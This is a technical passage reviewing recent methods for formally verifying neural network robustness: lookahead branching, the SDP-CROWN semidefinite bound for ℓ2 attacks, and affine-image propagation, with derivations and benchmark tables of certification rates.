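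Branching is also still improving. The usual rule in α,β-CROWN tries one split for each neuron on a shortlist before choosing. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two levels of splits near the top of the tree, where a poor choice wastes the most work. Their method solved up to 57% more problems in tests with α,β-CROWN and a second verifier, Marabou.

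### A semidefinite bound with one parameter per layer

The results so far are for attacks in which the change to each pixel is limited separately. An attacker may instead have a total budget ρ, so that the input lies in a Euclidean (ℓ2) ball of radius ρ around the clean image. Changing one pixel then leaves less of the budget for the others. Ordinary bound propagation does not account for this when it relaxes the ReLUs, because it encloses the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

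Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the ball. Consider one layer whose inputs x lie within ρ of a centre x̂, with outputs z = ReLU(x). For given coefficients c and slopes g, the method needs a constant h such that cᵀz ≥ gᵀx + h throughout the ball. For any λ > 0, a valid choice is

h = −(1/2) [λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + (1/λ) Σ_i min{c_i − g_i − λx̂_i, g_i + λx̂_i, 0}²].

Chiu and colleagues derive this from a semidefinite relaxation, but a short multiplier argument gives the same formula. Multiply the ball constraint ‖x − x̂‖² − ρ² ≤ 0 by λ/2 and add it to cᵀz − gᵀx. Then write x = z − s, where s is the ReLU slack. Since z_i s_i = 0, x_i² equals z_i² + s_i², and the sum separates into one expression per neuron plus a constant:

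(c_i − g_i − λx̂_i) z_i + (λ/2) z_i² + (g_i + λx̂_i) s_i + (λ/2) s_i².

Only one of z_i and s_i can be positive, so each expression has a simple minimum, and adding these minima to the constant gives h. A single multiplier λ covers the whole layer, whereas a lifted matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons. The verifier optimises λ and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

If the inputs of 100 neurons lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero, the largest possible sum of their outputs is 10. The triangle inequality gives z_i ≤ x_i/2 + 1/2, so the sum is at most 50 plus half the sum of the inputs, which is at most 55 on the ball. With the same slopes, the new formula replaces the constant 50 with 5 and gives a bound of exactly 10.

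The constant improved here by a factor of √100 = 10. Chiu and colleagues prove that √n is the largest possible improvement for one layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero. They write "at least" instead of "at most" in one place, but their formulas do not support "at least". If the objective involves only one neuron, the constant does not improve.

In deeper layers, the method needs a new ball for each layer's inputs. It multiplies the previous radius by the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. These factors multiply across layers, so Chiu and colleagues retrained their test networks to keep the product small. The product also gives a much simpler test, listed in the table as the Lipschitz test, which certifies an image if the margin is large enough compared with ρ times the product.

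| Network | Pixels and neurons | ρ | Attack accuracy | SDP-CROWN | Lipschitz test | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 77% (1 s) | 0% (304 s) |
| Colour, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 33% (0.3 s) | 3% (302 s) |
| Colour, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) | 6% (282 s) |

These results are for 200 images on one V100 graphics processor, with a 300-second limit for branching. The networks are too large for a full semidefinite solve, since the lifted matrix for the largest would have about 2.1 billion distinct entries. SDP-CROWN is incomplete, yet it certifies far more images than BICCOS. Part of this advantage comes from the retraining, because even the Lipschitz test beats BICCOS on all three networks.

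### Why boxes do not benefit directly

When the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit), the input set is already a box, and enclosing it in a ball removes the formula's advantage. In the example with 100 neurons, if each input lies between −1 and 1, the smallest ball containing the box has radius 10. The constant then rises from 5 to 50, the same as with the triangle inequality. If the coefficients differ between neurons, the ball gives a worse constant than the box.

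A semidefinite relaxation can still improve on a linear one for box inputs, because the weights make the neurons' inputs depend on each other. But it then needs a separate squared bound for each pixel, and one multiplier per layer is no longer enough.

### Keeping the shape of the input set

A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which can be much too wide in directions where the tilted ellipsoid is narrow. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the condition that the neuron inputs equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. It also optimises the slopes g freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from ordinary bound propagation.

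Keeping the tilted ellipsoid leads to a matrix inequality,

σI ⪰ D Wᵀ Λ W D,

where D contains the ellipsoid's half-widths, Λ has one multiplier per neuron, and a larger σ makes the bound worse. Enforcing this exactly would require a large semidefinite program. The method instead sets σ to the largest row sum of the right-hand matrix, taking the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. No eigenvalue can exceed this sum, so the bound is valid. Adjustable scaling factors for the rows and columns reduce the loss. The approach suits convolutional layers, where most off-diagonal entries are zero. In a dense layer with weights of mixed signs, the row sums can be much larger than the largest eigenvalue.

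The next table compares the methods on RTX 4090 GPUs, with a 150-second limit for branching. The first three networks come from the 2025 experiments, and the last three were trained without limits on their stretching factors.

| Network | ρ | Attack accuracy | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | New bound | New bound with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, MLP | 1.0 | 50.5% | 40.5% (58 s) | 32.5% (2 s) | 44% (2 s) | 49.5% (8 s) |
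| Digits, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 0% (150 s) | 79.5% (33 s) | 82.5% (5 s) | 82.5% (7 s) |
| Colour, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 6% (140 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (8 s) | 70.5% (14 s) |
| Digits, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| Digits, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
| Colour, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |

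On the nine networks from 2025, the new bound certifies 2 to 11.5 points more than SDP-CROWN without branching. The gain probably comes from the free slopes. The tilted ellipsoid seems to play no part, because both methods use the same propagated balls on these networks. On five networks without limited stretching, the new method uses the tilted ellipsoid only in the first layer and certifies 17 to 57.5 points more than the best earlier method. The Lipschitz test certifies no images on these five networks.

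The paper also extends the formula to boxes but does not test this extension. The bound for a ball uses only the largest row sum, while the bound for a box subtracts a sum over all the pixels. Without an experiment, it is unclear whether the box version would beat ordinary bound propagation on the pixel-wise problems used to test semidefinite cuts.

### Where a full semidefinite solve still leads

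In the 2025 experiments, a full semidefinite solve did best on MLP, the small fully connected digit network. Chiu and Zhang's low-rank method, which included no product constraints, certified 53% of the images in about 18 minutes each, compared with 41% in 173 seconds each for GCP-CROWN. Linear programming with the same neuron bounds certified only 9%, so most of the improvement came from the semidefinite relaxation.

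That lead has probably disappeared. In the 2026 paper, attack accuracy on this network is 50.5%, so no sound method could certify 53% (106) of the same images. Either the two experiments differ in some detail or at least five of the 106 certificates are false. On the 2026 images, the new bound with branching certifies 99 of the 101 that survive the attack, so a full semidefinite solve could certify at most two more.

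For pixel-wise attacks, the best evidence for semidefinite cuts still comes from the 6×100 network, where product constraints certified 90% of 100 images, 12 points more than Beta-CROWN did on the same images. Beta-CROWN branches but uses no general cuts. On the 9×100 network, the best semidefinite result at a radius confirmed to be the same is 22 points below Beta-CROWN's.

The main experiments with GCP-CROWN and BICCOS include neither network. Zhang and colleagues left out several sets of small fully connected networks because a mixed-integer solver can handle them directly. If that is also true of 6×100, an exact method could match the 90% and would return a counterexample for each unsafe image, which a semidefinite relaxation generally cannot do. A fair test would run the current α,β-CROWN for the same 55 minutes on each of these 100 images at radius 0.026.
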